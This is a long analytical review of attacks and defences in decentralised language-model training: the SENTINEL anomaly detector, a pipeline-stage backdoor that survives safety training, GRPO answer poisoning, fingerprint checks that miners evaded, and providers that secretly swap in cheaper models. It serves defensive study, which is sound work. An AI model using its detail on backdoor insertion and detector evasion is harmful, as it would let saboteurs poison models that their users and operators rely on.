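As a defence, Lu and colleagues gave each stage a copy of the previous stage's layers, so that it can repeat that stage's computation and raise an alarm if the results differ. Each stage also sends its output two stages ahead, so an attacker can't pass the check by lying about its input. The 2024 version claims that this detects every attack. But two colluding neighbouring stages could probably still avoid detection, because the second wouldn't report the first and their records would agree when the third checked them.

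The main drawback of duplicating all the work is that it takes roughly twice the computing power. *SENTINEL* gives a training speed of 6,483 tokens per second with duplication and 12,966 without it. The first figure is exactly half the second, so it appears to be calculated rather than measured. Repeating a random sample of the work would take less computing power, but some attacks do serious damage within a few steps, before a spot check is likely to find them.

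### How SENTINEL recognises a false signal

SENTINEL, which Pluralis published in March 2026, looks for unusual signals instead of recomputing them. Trusted machines called verifiers sit between the stages and inspect every signal that passes. In a system like the one behind Pluralis-8B, the trainers already carry these signals, so they can also serve as verifiers. Because trainers don't need graphics processors, the researchers estimate that each costs $0.15 an hour to run, against $1.21 for a worker.

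They tested seven ways of falsifying a signal. A worker can send the same number in every position, or random numbers. It can multiply the true signal by some factor, flip the signs of some of its entries, or add noise to it. It can also send a result from many steps earlier. The subtlest method, "invisible noise", sends random values with roughly the same average and spread as the true signal. A saboteur could use any of these, but constants, random values and old results would also suit a free rider, because they take almost no work to produce.

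Each verifier keeps a running average of the signals it sees at a stage:

m_new = β · m_old + (1 − β) · (average signal in this step)

In the main tests β was 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for gradients, so the newest step contributed 10% and 20% of their respective averages. The averages exclude flagged signals. When β was set to zero, verifiers compared each signal only with the current step's average. They flagged honest and malicious workers alike, and the loss reached 6.25.

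The verifier uses four measures of how far each new signal lies from the running average. The first is the average difference between corresponding entries, and the second is the squared difference after rescaling both signals to the same average and spread. The third is the share of entries with opposite signs, and the fourth uses random projections to compare the overall distribution of values. The verifier flags a worker if any one measure is unusual. Against a mixture of attacks, using all four gave a final loss of 3.83. The best single measure gave 3.88, and each of the other three alone gave a loss above 6.

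The threshold for "unusual" adapts during training. A verifier flags a worker when:

|Γ − q₂| ≥ k · (q₃ − q₁)

Γ is the distance for the new signal. Among acceptable signals from the last 100 steps, a quarter had distances below q₁, half below q₂ and three quarters below q₃. If these values are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and k is 1.5, the verifier accepts distances between 0.7 and 1.3. It adjusts k to keep false alarms near a chosen rate, such as 1%. The lower limit is useful because a worker that simply returned the running average would have a suspiciously small distance of zero.

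A worker receives a warning for each mild violation and a permanent ban after five warnings. It loses one warning after 100 clean steps in a row, which protects honest workers with occasional faults. A deviation more than 100 times the threshold leads to an immediate ban. An attacker who knows these rules could misbehave about once every 100 steps without being banned, but it would gain little because the system limits the effect of each flagged batch.

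The system marks the batch as tainted so that later verifiers ignore anything odd about it and don't blame the honest workers who process it. During the backward pass, the affected workers receive the running average of past gradients in place of the real ones, and training continues without alerting the attacker to the change. If a verifier flags more than half the workers in a stage at once, it treats this as a natural change in the data or the model and clears the flags.

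### Loss and detection under attack

The main test trained a Llama-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters for 5,000 steps on C4, a collection of web text. Each of the model's 16 layers formed a stage with eight workers, and the researchers simulated all 128 workers on at most 24 graphics processors. After 1,000 honest steps, about a quarter of the workers outside the protected first and last stages became malicious. Only a quarter of these attacked at the same time. The loss without an attack was 3.82.

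| False signal | Sent as | Loss without SENTINEL | Loss with SENTINEL | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | activations | 11.76 | 3.81 | 1.00 |
| Random values | activations | 7.78 | 3.83 | 1.00 |
| All signs flipped | activations | 4.11 | 3.82 | 1.00 |
| 1% of signs flipped | activations | 4.67 | 3.83 | 1.00 |
| Added noise | activations | 3.89 | 3.83 | 0.88 |
| Results 100 steps old | activations | 7.68 | 3.84 | 0.94 |
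| Invisible noise | activations | 7.68 | 3.83 | 1.00 |
| All zeros | gradients | 3.94 | 3.83 | 1.00 |
| Random values | gradients | 9.60 | 3.82 | 1.00 |
| All signs flipped | gradients | 3.89 | 3.89 | 0 |
| 1% of signs flipped | gradients | 3.98 | 3.99 | 0 |
| Added noise | gradients | 10.81 | 3.83 | 1.00 |
| Results 100 steps old | gradients | 10.16 | 3.83 | 1.00 |
| Invisible noise | gradients | 4.18 | 3.94 | 0.88 |

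A model would get a loss of 11.76 by giving every token in Llama 3's vocabulary the same probability, so sending zeros destroyed everything the model had learned. SENTINEL stopped nearly all the attacks that did this much damage, usually within about seven steps. It took 100 to 230 steps to ban workers that added invisible noise to their gradients, and it missed about a fifth to a quarter of them.

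In a harder test, three of the eight workers in each open stage attacked at once, each with a randomly chosen method. The final loss on C4 was 3.83, almost the same as without an attack. The detection rates correspond to banning 36 of the 39 attackers along with seven honest workers. An operator with plenty of volunteers might accept this, but the owners of the honest workers would lose their place in the run and any pay.

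The researchers also varied how many attackers started at the same moment. With three malicious workers in every eight, detection of invisible noise in activations worked well until more than 60% of the malicious workers attacked together. That threshold is less than a quarter of all workers in the stage. Beyond it, the verifiers banned many more honest workers. "Collusion" here meant only that attackers started together, not that they agreed on what to send. Attackers who all pushed the running average in the same direction could be harder to catch.

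One test used attackers who knew how the defence worked. They kept their own running average and sent signals that drifted from it towards a chosen target. SENTINEL caught every attacker. But without a defence, this attack raised the loss to 7.78, about as high as random values did, so it wasn't especially subtle. A more careful attacker would reduce the drift until SENTINEL no longer detected it, and the paper doesn't report how much damage that could do.

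### Larger models and real machines

The largest model had 4 billion parameters and 176 workers in 22 stages. SENTINEL caught 69% of the attackers, and the final loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 for a clean run. Both runs used only about 490 million tokens, roughly a thousandth of what Pluralis-8B processed, so they show little about attacks late in training, when honest gradients are smaller. In longer tests of 30,000 steps, half the workers in each stage were malicious but only one attacked at a time. The 0.6-billion-parameter model finished within 0.01 of its clean loss on all three datasets.

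SENTINEL's settings didn't always work at a different scale. In a test with 1.2 billion parameters and 64 workers, it caught every worker that sent old activations, but only 37.5% of the workers it banned were malicious. Three in eight workers were malicious, so banning everyone would have given the same result. With 256 workers, it caught only 26% of those that added noise to their activations, and the loss was 3.98, compared with about 3.90 when it caught all the attackers. The researchers did little tuning for these tests, but a real operator would also have trouble tuning the detector for attacks it hadn't seen.

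The most realistic test used 128 separate cloud machines and 32 trainers for 2,500 steps. Attacks disrupted training without a defence, but the run stayed stable with SENTINEL. Under a mixture of activation and gradient attacks, SENTINEL caught two thirds of the malicious workers and banned no honest ones. Each trainer kept its own running averages and shared its warnings through the network's common directory. With this setup, one missed attacker can gradually corrupt every trainer's averages, because trainers choose workers at random. Honest workers would then look unusual, and the trainers could ban a whole stage of them.

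### What SENTINEL takes for granted

SENTINEL's verifiers must be honest and see every signal. Pluralis can arrange this where its own trainers carry the data, but in its newer design workers send activations directly to one another. SENTINEL would then need either extra machines between workers, which would slow the exchange, or another way to inspect the traffic.

The workers holding the first and last stages must be honest too. Otherwise they could poison the training text or the loss before a verifier had anything to compare. Pluralis-8B met this condition because Pluralis ran both stages itself.

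Training also has to begin with honest workers only, so that the verifiers can learn what signals are normal. Switching on detection too early leads to many false bans, because signals change quickly at the start. Starting on the operator's own machines is common and barely reduces openness if the rest of the run is long. The harder problem is that honest signals may vary more in a public run than they did in the simulation, where all workers in a stage had the same parameters. In its earlier public run, Pluralis found that some workers managed to average with only 10% of their peers, and newcomers could join with parameters up to five rounds old. The verifiers would have to either tolerate larger differences, which would help attackers, or ban more honest workers.

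Finally, fewer than half the workers in each stage may be malicious. The paper gives a condition under which random assignment makes this likely:

b ≤ dp/2 − p · √((d/2) · ln(p/ε))

Here b is the total number of malicious workers, p the number of stages, d the number of workers in each, and ε the accepted risk that some stage loses its honest majority. With 100 workers in each of 13 stages and a 5% risk, the formula allows 433 attackers among 1,300 workers. With eight workers per stage, as in the main test, the right-hand side is negative, so the formula can't guarantee an honest majority even with only one attacker.

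The formula is cautious, but the risk is still high when calculated directly. If each worker has a 25% chance of being malicious, there is about a 79% chance that at least one of 13 eight-worker stages will be half malicious or worse. The experiments avoided this by putting a fixed number of attackers in each stage, which a real operator can't do without knowing who the attackers are. In the middle stages of Pluralis-8B, contributors owned about three quarters of the machines, so an honest majority depended on enough of them being honest.

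### Whether undetected attacks do little harm

*SENTINEL* argues that the attacks it misses don't matter much, because a signal close enough to normal to escape detection can't push training far off course. The results generally support this. Almost every attack that raised the loss above 5 was easy to catch, and many of the attacks it missed had a small effect.

Gradient sign flips are an important exception. When attackers flipped 1% of the signs, SENTINEL caught nobody and the final loss was 3.99, which is 0.17 higher than in a clean run. That increase is larger than the 0.10 improvement from doubling the model's size, which brought the loss of a clean run down to 3.72 on somewhat less text. Training didn't collapse, but few people would pay for a large run if they expected to lose that much.

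Sign flips in gradients probably escape detection because honest gradients vary so much from batch to batch that their running average is close to zero. If the average for one entry is 0.01 and the honest value is 0.50, the distance between them is 0.49. Flipping the sign gives −0.50 and a distance of 0.51, which is almost the same. Activations have a steadier pattern, so flipping their signs is easier to detect.

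The paper also offers a mathematical argument. It shows that after T steps:

average squared gradient ≤ (L₀ − L*) / (αT) + (C · ζ² + D · σ²) / α

L₀ is the starting loss and L* is the lowest possible loss. σ measures the ordinary noise in training, ζ is the largest gradient distortion that undetected attackers can cause, and α, C and D depend on the training settings. The first term shrinks as training continues, but the second doesn't, so the attackers may keep the model from fully converging. The paper sets ζ in proportion to the detection threshold, which would mean a stricter threshold always limits the damage.

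This last step doesn't hold in general. The proof shows that a small enough change to a signal can't trigger the alarm, but the conclusion requires the converse, that any change which doesn't trigger the alarm is small. Flipping every sign in a gradient changes it by twice its length, yet SENTINEL detected none of the workers that did this. The bound on training is still useful if ζ is known, but you can't determine ζ from the threshold alone.

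Even if ζ were known, a small gradient would only mean that the model had little left to learn from its training text. Many different models meet that condition, and some could contain a backdoor.

### A backdoor planted from one stage

In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026), Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues planted a backdoor from the middle of a pipeline. The researchers work at Gensyn, which develops decentralised training, and at several universities. They split a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model into four equal stages and fine-tuned it on conversations about finance. The attacker was the only worker in the second stage. It never saw the text going into the model or the answers coming out.

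Before joint training began, the attacker used its own copy of the public starting model to prepare altered parameters for its stage. These made the model answer dangerous requests whenever the prompt contained a secret trigger. During joint training, the attacker gradually blended the alterations into its stage while the other workers trained normally.

The normally trained model gave safe responses to 80% of the dangerous requests. With the attack and the trigger, this fell to 6%. A separate safety model, Llama Guard 3, judged the responses. The finance training may have caused some of the normal model's unsafe responses, since fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when nobody intends it to.

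After Ersoy and colleagues gave the finished model additional safety training, the backdoor still worked on about 60% of the dangerous requests. When they added all the alterations at the start instead of gradually, the same training removed the backdoor. An operator who tested a clean-up method only on the simpler attack could therefore be far too confident in it.

The validation loss on the finance data hardly changed, since ordinary conversations are unlikely to contain the trigger. Undetected sign flips raise this loss more than the backdoor does, but most users would much rather have a slightly less accurate model than one that helps a stranger make malware. Although a normal training loss is good evidence that the model is learning its task, it can hardly rule out tampering.

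The attack has only been shown on one small model and one dataset. The attacker controlled a quarter of the layers, whereas each middle stage of Pluralis-8B contained an eighth of the layers and ran on about 16 machines. Those machines regularly averaged part of their parameters, which would dilute one worker's alterations but also spread some of them to the other machines. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger. The attacker also needs to know the starting model and which layers they will hold. This is realistic when people fine-tune a public model together, but it is less clear how an attacker could prepare the alterations for a model trained from scratch.

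### Defences that might catch it

No published study appears to have tested a defence against this attack. Ersoy and colleagues leave countermeasures to future research, and the SENTINEL paper lists backdoors among the threats it doesn't address. SENTINEL would probably struggle to detect the attack, because the attacker sends the activations that its altered layers really produce, and these may look close to normal on ordinary text. The changes also arrive gradually, so SENTINEL's running average could drift with them, especially if the attacker is the only worker in its stage.

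Backdoor defences for other kinds of decentralised training are hard to apply to pipeline-parallel training. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes CHORUS, a detector that examines the adapters participants share with their neighbours. In one test without a defence, a single attacker among 16 participants planted a backdoor that worked up to 78% of the time in an honest participant's model. There was little sign of it for the first 12 rounds. Workers in different pipeline stages exchange only activations and gradients, not adapters, and a worker that is alone in its stage has no peer whose parameters could be compared with its own.

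The defence in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) relies on backdoors fading as honest training continues. One trainer at a time updates the whole model, and the owner chooses each trainer at random. If a backdoor needs five malicious steps in a row and 20% of trainers are malicious, the chance that any given five steps are all malicious is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. The owner also verifies 10% of the steps and, after catching a trainer cheating, chooses that trainer less often. Attackers don't know when training will end, so they can't save the backdoor for the last few steps.

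A worker that is alone in a pipeline stage takes part in every step, so random selection never replaces it with an honest one. It can keep restoring the backdoor as fast as the other stages' training weakens it. Organisers also tend to announce how long a public run will last. The 60% success rate after safety training is another reason not to rely on backdoors fading, although Seddik and colleagues studied a different attack. Their idea of verifying a random sample of steps may be more useful in a pipeline. The checks would have to cover the worker's parameter changes as well as its activations, because an altered stage can process every example correctly.

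A reliable check on participants' software would also stop the attack, because the standard training program doesn't add prepared alterations. Pluralis checked participants' software in its earlier public run, but called this a weak form of verification and planned to add checks on each stage's work.

Duplicating layers, as Lu and colleagues proposed in 2023, might work better. If the next stage keeps its own copy of the attacker's layers and applies every legitimate update to it, the copy won't contain the prepared alterations, so its results should start to differ from the attacker's soon after the blending begins. As in proof of learning, the check would have to allow for rounding differences, and an attacker could try to keep each alteration small enough to pass. The gap between the two sets of layers would still grow unless the copy was refreshed from the attacker's parameters, which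 would transfer the backdoor too.

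## Decentralised reinforcement learning: poisoned answers shared between nodes

In decentralised reinforcement learning, the participants, or nodes, exchange written answers to questions. People can read these answers, unlike the activations that workers exchange in a pipeline, and anyone can check whether they are correct. But a correct answer can also contain something harmful, and a model that trains on it learns both.

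### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

Most of these systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that the paper *DeepSeekMath* introduced in 2024. The model writes several answers to each question, and a mathematics answer typically earns a reward of 1 if its final result is correct and 0 if it isn't. GRPO then works out each answer's advantage, which measures how well it did compared with the rest of its group:

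advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model writes four answers and two are right. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so their average and standard deviation are both 0.5. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each wrong one gets −1. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the advantage estimate depends on how the program calculates the standard deviation, and another common formula would give ±0.87 here. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

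As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a right answer has an advantage of +1, training makes both its useful steps and any irrelevant remarks in it more likely.

Suppose an attacker wrote one of the two right answers and began it with "All hail to the thief". Those words get +1 like the rest of the answer. If the other three answers open in the usual way, the usual opening gets +1 once and −1 twice, for a total of −1. The model becomes more likely to start with the attacker's phrase and less likely to start normally, although neither opening affects the mathematics. The effect builds up as this is repeated on further questions.

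Dividing by the standard deviation also produces larger advantages when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. If only one answer in 12 is right, its advantage is 3.3. An attacker who knows the solutions can therefore have a strong effect early in training, when the honest nodes still get most questions wrong.

### Sharing text instead of updates

In INTELLECT-2, writing the answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as learning from them. Nodes can divide the writing and send each other the text. Each node then collects everyone's answers, calculates the rewards and advantages, and trains its own copy of the model. In the main experiments on poisoned answers, a batch had 384 answers of at most 1,024 tokens each, which is no more than 1.6 megabytes at four bytes per token. An update to the 1.5-billion-parameter model used in those experiments would take up 3 gigabytes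 at two bytes per parameter.

*Hail to the Thief* describes two ways of dividing the work between nodes. In horizontal training, all nodes answer the same questions, and each writes a few answers in every group. In vertical training, each node chooses its own questions and writes the whole group of answers to each one, which gives an attacker much more control.

Robust aggregation can't help, because the nodes don't send updates. A node could discard answers with unusual rewards, but this would also remove the rare right answers that the model needs early in training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that GRPO is hard to poison through human preference labels when one trusted operator runs it, because it doesn't use any. Letting strangers write the answers gives attackers another way to poison the model.

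### Four ways to poison a right answer

Nikolay Blagoev, Oğuzhan Ersoy and Lydia Chen, of Gensyn and the University of Neuchâtel, tested four attacks. They trained four copies of Qwen2.5, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and made one of the four nodes malicious. Each training step used 32 mathematics problems with 12 answers each. A coding version of the model solved the problems by writing short programs. The researchers repeated each 100-step experiment five times.

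In the first attack, the malicious node added "All hail to the thief" to the start of its reasoning. In the second, it wrote that 2 + 2 or 2 × 2 equals 5 in the middle of a solution but still gave the correct final answer. The third attack changed programs so that they did basic arithmetic with an outside code library. An attacker who owned the library could make it harmful after people had started using the model. In the fourth, the malicious node asked the model each question 80 times and submitted the longest answer among those with the highest reward.

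| Attack | Division of questions | Effect on the honest nodes' models |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted phrase | horizontal | in almost 100% of answers within 40 steps |
| False arithmetic | vertical | success levelled off at about 90% |
| Outside library | horizontal | success of just over 50% |
| Needlessly long answers | vertical | answers more than doubled in length |

The figure for false arithmetic understates the harm. Honest models sometimes wrote that 2 + 2 makes 3 or that 2 × 2 makes 6, and the researchers counted these as failed attacks. The honest models also carried their mistakes through to the final answer, which the attacker had avoided doing. Their accuracy fell sharply on new questions that involved 2 + 2 or 2 × 2. The library attack did less well partly because many programs didn't need any of the library's four functions. Some models called a function that the library didn't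 have, which also counted as a failure.

In the researchers' tests, keeping the correct answers secret did not weaken the inserted-phrase attack or the long-answer attack. The malicious node instead solved each question several times and took the most common result as the correct one. GRPO can include a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but this gave almost no protection against the inserted phrase, even at a setting that harmed normal learning.

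### How many poisoned answers an attacker needs

Suppose a share p of the answers in a group are poisoned and right, and all the others are wrong. The average reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Multiplying each poisoned answer's advantage by their share of the group gives their combined effect:

combined effect = p × (1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √(p(1 − p))

This is largest, at 0.5, when half the answers are poisoned. It is 0.4 when a fifth are poisoned, but zero when all are, because every answer then has the same reward. A node that writes a whole group therefore has the most effect when it poisons half the answers and makes the other half wrong.

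In horizontal training, the attacker can't control what the other nodes write, and the attack weakens as those nodes get more answers right. In a group of 12 answers, three of them poisoned, each poisoned answer has an advantage of 1.7 if the other nine are wrong. If six of the nine are right, this falls to 0.6, and the six right answers without the phrase get the same advantage.

The experiments fit this pattern. When all nodes answered the same questions, the inserted phrase stopped spreading once the malicious share was very low. Reducing the share had little effect on the false arithmetic when each node chose its own questions.

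The researchers also attacked a model with 3 billion parameters. Most attacks took longer to work, as the theory predicts for a model that gets more questions right, but their success rate still passed 50% after 20 steps. The library attack did no better than before. The long answers had a much greater effect, perhaps because a larger model can sustain longer reasoning.

INTELLECT-2 is about ten times the size of that model and was trained from a model already good at mathematics, so an attack might progress more slowly. But its developers removed questions that a smaller model solved more than half the time. Right answers are scarcer on the harder questions that remain, so a poisoned right answer has more influence.

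### Checking whether the model could have written an answer

If all nodes hold the same model, each can run a received answer through its own copy and check how likely each token was. The models in the experiments always chose from the 50 most likely tokens, so they could not have generated any token outside the top 50. The check needs only one pass through the model, which takes much less computation than generating the answer.

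The check stopped the inserted phrase and the outside library. It caught only about 20% of the false arithmetic, according to a blog summary of *Hail to the Thief*, because "5" is quite a likely continuation of "2 + 2 =" even for a model that usually gets it right. The researchers don't give a false-alarm rate. An honest answer from the same model with the same settings should pass, although small rounding differences can push a token just outside the top 50. The check doesn't work when nodes train different models, since a token unlikely under one may be normal for another.

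### Asking a second model to judge

The other defence works for any mixture of models. A judge model, here a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, checks each answer for mistakes or irrelevant material. Any answer it rejects gets zero reward. The researchers tested judges of three sizes on 100 answers from each of two attacks, and on correct solutions from the dataset. They also tried asking the 14-billion-parameter judge for a verdict without written criticism.

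| Judge | False arithmetic accepted | Inserted phrase accepted | Honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, criticism first | 1.5% | 3.8% | 74.8% |
| 14B, verdict only | 19.4% | 86% | 95% |
| 7B, criticism first | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 32B, criticism first | 1.2% | 37% | 96% |

The judge that caught the most attacks also rejected about a quarter of the honest solutions. This is a fivefold increase over the same judge without the written criticism, though the researchers call it slight. A rejected answer counts as wrong, so the model learns to avoid it. If two of four answers are right and the judge rejects one of them, the accepted answer gets an advantage of +1.7 and the rejected one gets −0.6, instead of +1 each. The honest solutions came from the dataset, so the rejection rate could be different for answers that models write during training.

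The largest judge was the most accurate on mathematics but often ignored the inserted phrase, perhaps because it mainly checked the calculations. A different prompt might fix this, but an operator would have to anticipate the attack to write one.

In training, the 14-billion-parameter judge completely stopped the inserted phrase and the outside library. False arithmetic still spread for about 50 steps before the honest models unlearned it. The evidence on code is less consistent, because the blog summary said the researchers hadn't managed to use the judge for code. They also didn't test attackers who write text designed to fool the judge, although language models used as judges have a well-known weakness to such text.

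Using the model in training as its own judge would avoid running a second model, but this failed. The 1.5-billion-parameter model received rewards for good answers but not for good judgements, and it soon learned to approve everything, including the attacker's answers.

### Why long answers get through

Neither defence stopped the long answers. The attacker only chose which of the model's own answers the other nodes saw, so every token was plausible. The reasoning was also correct, so the judge had no mistake to find.

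In other experiments, attackers who controlled ordinary fine-tuning data had much larger effects. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models* (2024), a single poisoned example, which cost less than a dollar to add through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, made GPT-4o repeat itself up to its limit of 16,000 tokens. Such repetition is easy to notice, but Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BadThink*, instead trained models to reason at great length only when a question contained an oddly worded instruction. With 10% of the training examples poisoned, this trigger made a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning 17 times longer. They say the attack leaves the final answers intact. This was roughly true for their two largest models, but the accuracy of some smaller ones collapsed on one of the two tests.

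Neither study involved decentralised training. Planting such a trigger through shared answers could be difficult, because the trigger has to appear in the question and the nodes normally take their questions from a common dataset. An attacker could instead use a feature that some questions already have, as the false-arithmetic attack did with 2 + 2.

*Hail to the Thief* suggests a limit on answer length for each kind of task. The limit would have to be close to the normal length to make much difference, since the attack only selects from lengths that the model already produces. Raising the maximum from 1,024 tokens to 1,280 or 1,536 didn't make the poisoned models' answers much longer.

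A tight token limit makes the model worse at hard questions. In *BadReasoner*, Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025) trained models to add one or two rounds of supposedly redundant checking when the word "TODO" appeared once or twice in the prompt. On easy school problems, a 32-billion-parameter model used 136, 322 and 417 tokens with zero, one and two triggers, and its accuracy stayed between 82% and 86%. On harder problems it used 243, 680 and 871 tokens, and its accuracy rose from 46% to 69% and then 76%. A 500-token limit would have saved computation on the easy problems without much harm, but it would have cut off useful work on the hard ones. An honest answer that reaches the limit before its conclusion also gets no reward, which teaches the model to avoid long reasoning.

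INTELLECT-2 used a softer limit. Each question came with a target length, and an answer lost 0.0003 points for every token above or below it. With a target of 4,000 tokens, a right answer of 6,000 tokens scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, while one of 8,000 tokens scores −0.2, less than the 0 given to a wrong answer of the target length. The developers added the penalty to let users control how long the model thinks, but it would also discourage padding. An attacker could still add up to about 3,300 tokens to a right answer and score above 0.

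Another change to GRPO in INTELLECT-2 may help the attacker. The original method averages over the tokens in each answer, and *OR Else* mentions research showing that this can make answers grow longer even without an attack. INTELLECT-2 instead counts every token equally, which should reduce this bias but gives an 8,000-token answer four times the total influence of a 2,000-token one with the same advantage.

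### TOPLOC and the checks in INTELLECT-2

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run with a different design from the Gensyn experiments. Strangers' machines only wrote answers. Trusted validators checked those answers, and then Prime Intellect's own computers did all the training. The run made QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model, slightly better at mathematics and coding. Its score on one mathematics competition rose from 76.6% to 78.8%.

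The main risk the company planned for was a worker using a cheaper model than the one it had been told to run. Companies that sell access to models can cheat their customers in the same way. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) introduced a check for this. Just before a model picks a token, it computes a long list of numbers called its final hidden state. Every 32 tokens, the worker records the 128 largest values in this list and their positions, since large values are the least affected by rounding differences between chips. The software stores them as the coefficients of a polynomial, so each record takes only 258 bytes.

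The validator runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the values. This can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because the model can process all the tokens at once instead of one after another. The validator rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their order of magnitude, or if the remaining digits are too far apart. Honest answers had at most 28 such differences in order of magnitude across several types of graphics card and software. An altered prompt caused at least 67, and a different model at least 125. Ong and colleagues found no false alarms or missed substitutions in these tests, but warn that a slightly fine-tuned model would be much harder to detect.

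They also identify a more basic gap. A cheater can generate the text with a small model, then run it once through the large model to get the correct hidden states. TOPLOC shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A poisoner could use the same method to produce a valid record for any answer written by hand.

INTELLECT-2 therefore had further checks. One examined the probability that the large model assigned to each token, because text from a smaller model contains unusually many very unlikely tokens. Another required each answer to reach the maximum length or finish with an end marker that had a probability above 10%, so that workers couldn't save effort by stopping early. A formula determined each worker's questions from its address and the step number, so that workers couldn't pick easy ones. Validators checked a random sample of submissions, and a worker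 that failed lost money and its place in the run.

Jaghouar and colleagues mention a check that reported rewards were within a plausible range, but they don't mention recalculating the rewards. The workers' machines ran the tests of generated code. If the validators didn't repeat those tests, a worker could have reported the maximum reward for a wrong answer.

### What grail's operators found

Grail is a project of Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B. It ran on Bittensor and paid miners in the network's currency to write answers for a central trainer. TAO Daily's *Covenant AI TGIF #27* lists it as Subnet 81. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a run that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in 100 rounds of about six minutes each. The model's accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 12.7% to 47.6%, about the same as in a conventional run.

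Grail's main check is similar to TOPLOC. At 16 positions in an answer, the validator checks a 4-byte fingerprint of the 32 largest values in the hidden state. Templar Research calculates that a miner would have at most a 0.16% chance of guessing one fingerprint, and virtually no chance of guessing all 16. But some miners avoided guessing by using a trick that Ong and colleagues had warned about. They wrote the text with a small model and used the correct one only to produce the fingerprints. Others changed the first few tokens of an answer to include a shortcut or the solution itself. This made the answers much shorter, because the model no longer had to work the problem out.

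These miners were probably trying to earn more, but the Gensyn attacker inserted its phrase the same way, by changing the start of an answer. Grail's developers responded by adding a second check. The validator calculates the probability of every token and finds the 10th percentile, the level that only a tenth of the tokens fall below. An unusually low value suggests that another model or a person wrote part of the text. The validator runs this check on the whole answer and again on the beginning.

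A miner that fails the fingerprint check is banned for about two hours. The probability check sometimes flags honest answers, so it leads to a ban only if a large share of a miner's answers fail. Grail's validators also recalculate the rewards. However, the trainer uses each batch while the validators are still checking it, so a cheat can affect one round, or about three updates, before the ban. In the Gensyn experiments, the inserted phrase took tens of steps to spread, so an attacker would probably have to keep coming back under new names to succeed.

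*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a later version of grail that still relies on fingerprints and a central trainer.

### Which attacks these checks would catch

Nobody has published a test of the four Gensyn attacks against INTELLECT-2 or grail. The first two columns of results in the table below come from the experiments, and the last two are estimates based on how the checks work.

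| Attack | Top-50 check | 14B judge | INTELLECT-2 | grail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted phrase | stopped | stopped | probably missed | probably caught at the start of an answer |
| False arithmetic | about 20% caught | spread, then faded | probably missed | probably missed |
| Outside library | stopped | stopped | missed in long answers | missed in long answers |
| Needlessly long answers | missed | missed | missed, but the length penalty helps | missed, but the pay rule helps |

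The estimates for short insertions are low because both systems look at the overall pattern of probabilities. A five-token phrase makes up 0.5% of a 1,000-token answer and would barely change the 10th percentile. If the phrase falls within the first 50 tokens, it makes up a tenth of them, so grail's separate check of the beginning has a better chance of catching it. A false sum usually changes just one token, but both systems assign the questions, so an attacker would have to wait for one that involved 2 + 2. The Gensyn check is stricter because it rejects an answer if even one token is outside the top 50.

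Grail pays miners in proportion to the fourth power of the number of valid answers they submit. A miner that writes two answers and submits only the longer one halves its output, which cuts its score to a sixteenth. Choosing the longest of 80 would cut it to about one 41-millionth. Since the trainer takes answers from miners with high scores, an attacker without enough extra hardware to keep up its output would lose influence as well as pay. The trainer receives three to four times as many answers as it needs, and gives priority to groups that earn more reward per token.

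Checking that answers can be reproduced exactly could stop all four attacks. Models choose tokens using random numbers, so if the operator assigned the random numbers for each answer, an honest node could produce only one result. A validator could generate the same answer and reject anything different, including a long answer that the attacker had picked from 80 attempts. *Hail to the Thief* proposes a version of this but doesn't test it. Every machine would have to produce identical results down to the last bit, which different chips and software normally don't. Grail's miners gain much of their speed from choosing their own chips and software. A miner with one A100 graphics card and the standard program writes about 128 answers per round, while the best miner submits more than 7,000, probably by combining many cards with heavily modified software.

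## Inference providers that serve a cheaper model

Prime Intellect could check INTELLECT-2's workers because its validators had their own copy of the model, but someone who pays a company for a model's answers usually sees only the answer and the bill.

### How providers save money or overcharge

If a provider charges $10 per million tokens and spends $6 running the advertised model, it makes a profit of $4. Switching to a smaller model that costs $1 to run raises the profit to $9. Switching for only a tenth of requests raises it to $4.50, with much less risk that customers notice. The substitute could also be an older release, or a compressed (quantised) copy of the advertised model that stores each parameter in fewer bits. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 70 gigabytes at 8 bits, so the compressed copy needs about half as much graphics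 memory.

A provider can also run the right model but overstate the number of tokens. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and most large providers charge for this reasoning but show only a summary. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example of a request that used 2,624 hidden reasoning tokens. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes naive inflation, where the provider reports a false count, from adaptive inflation, where it pads the hidden reasoning with worthless text.

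One answer rarely reveals a substitution, because models choose tokens partly at random and different models often give the same answer. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, scored 42.9%, so a correct answer is almost equally likely from either. The gap was wider in competition mathematics, at 14.4% and 3.3%, but both models still got most questions wrong.

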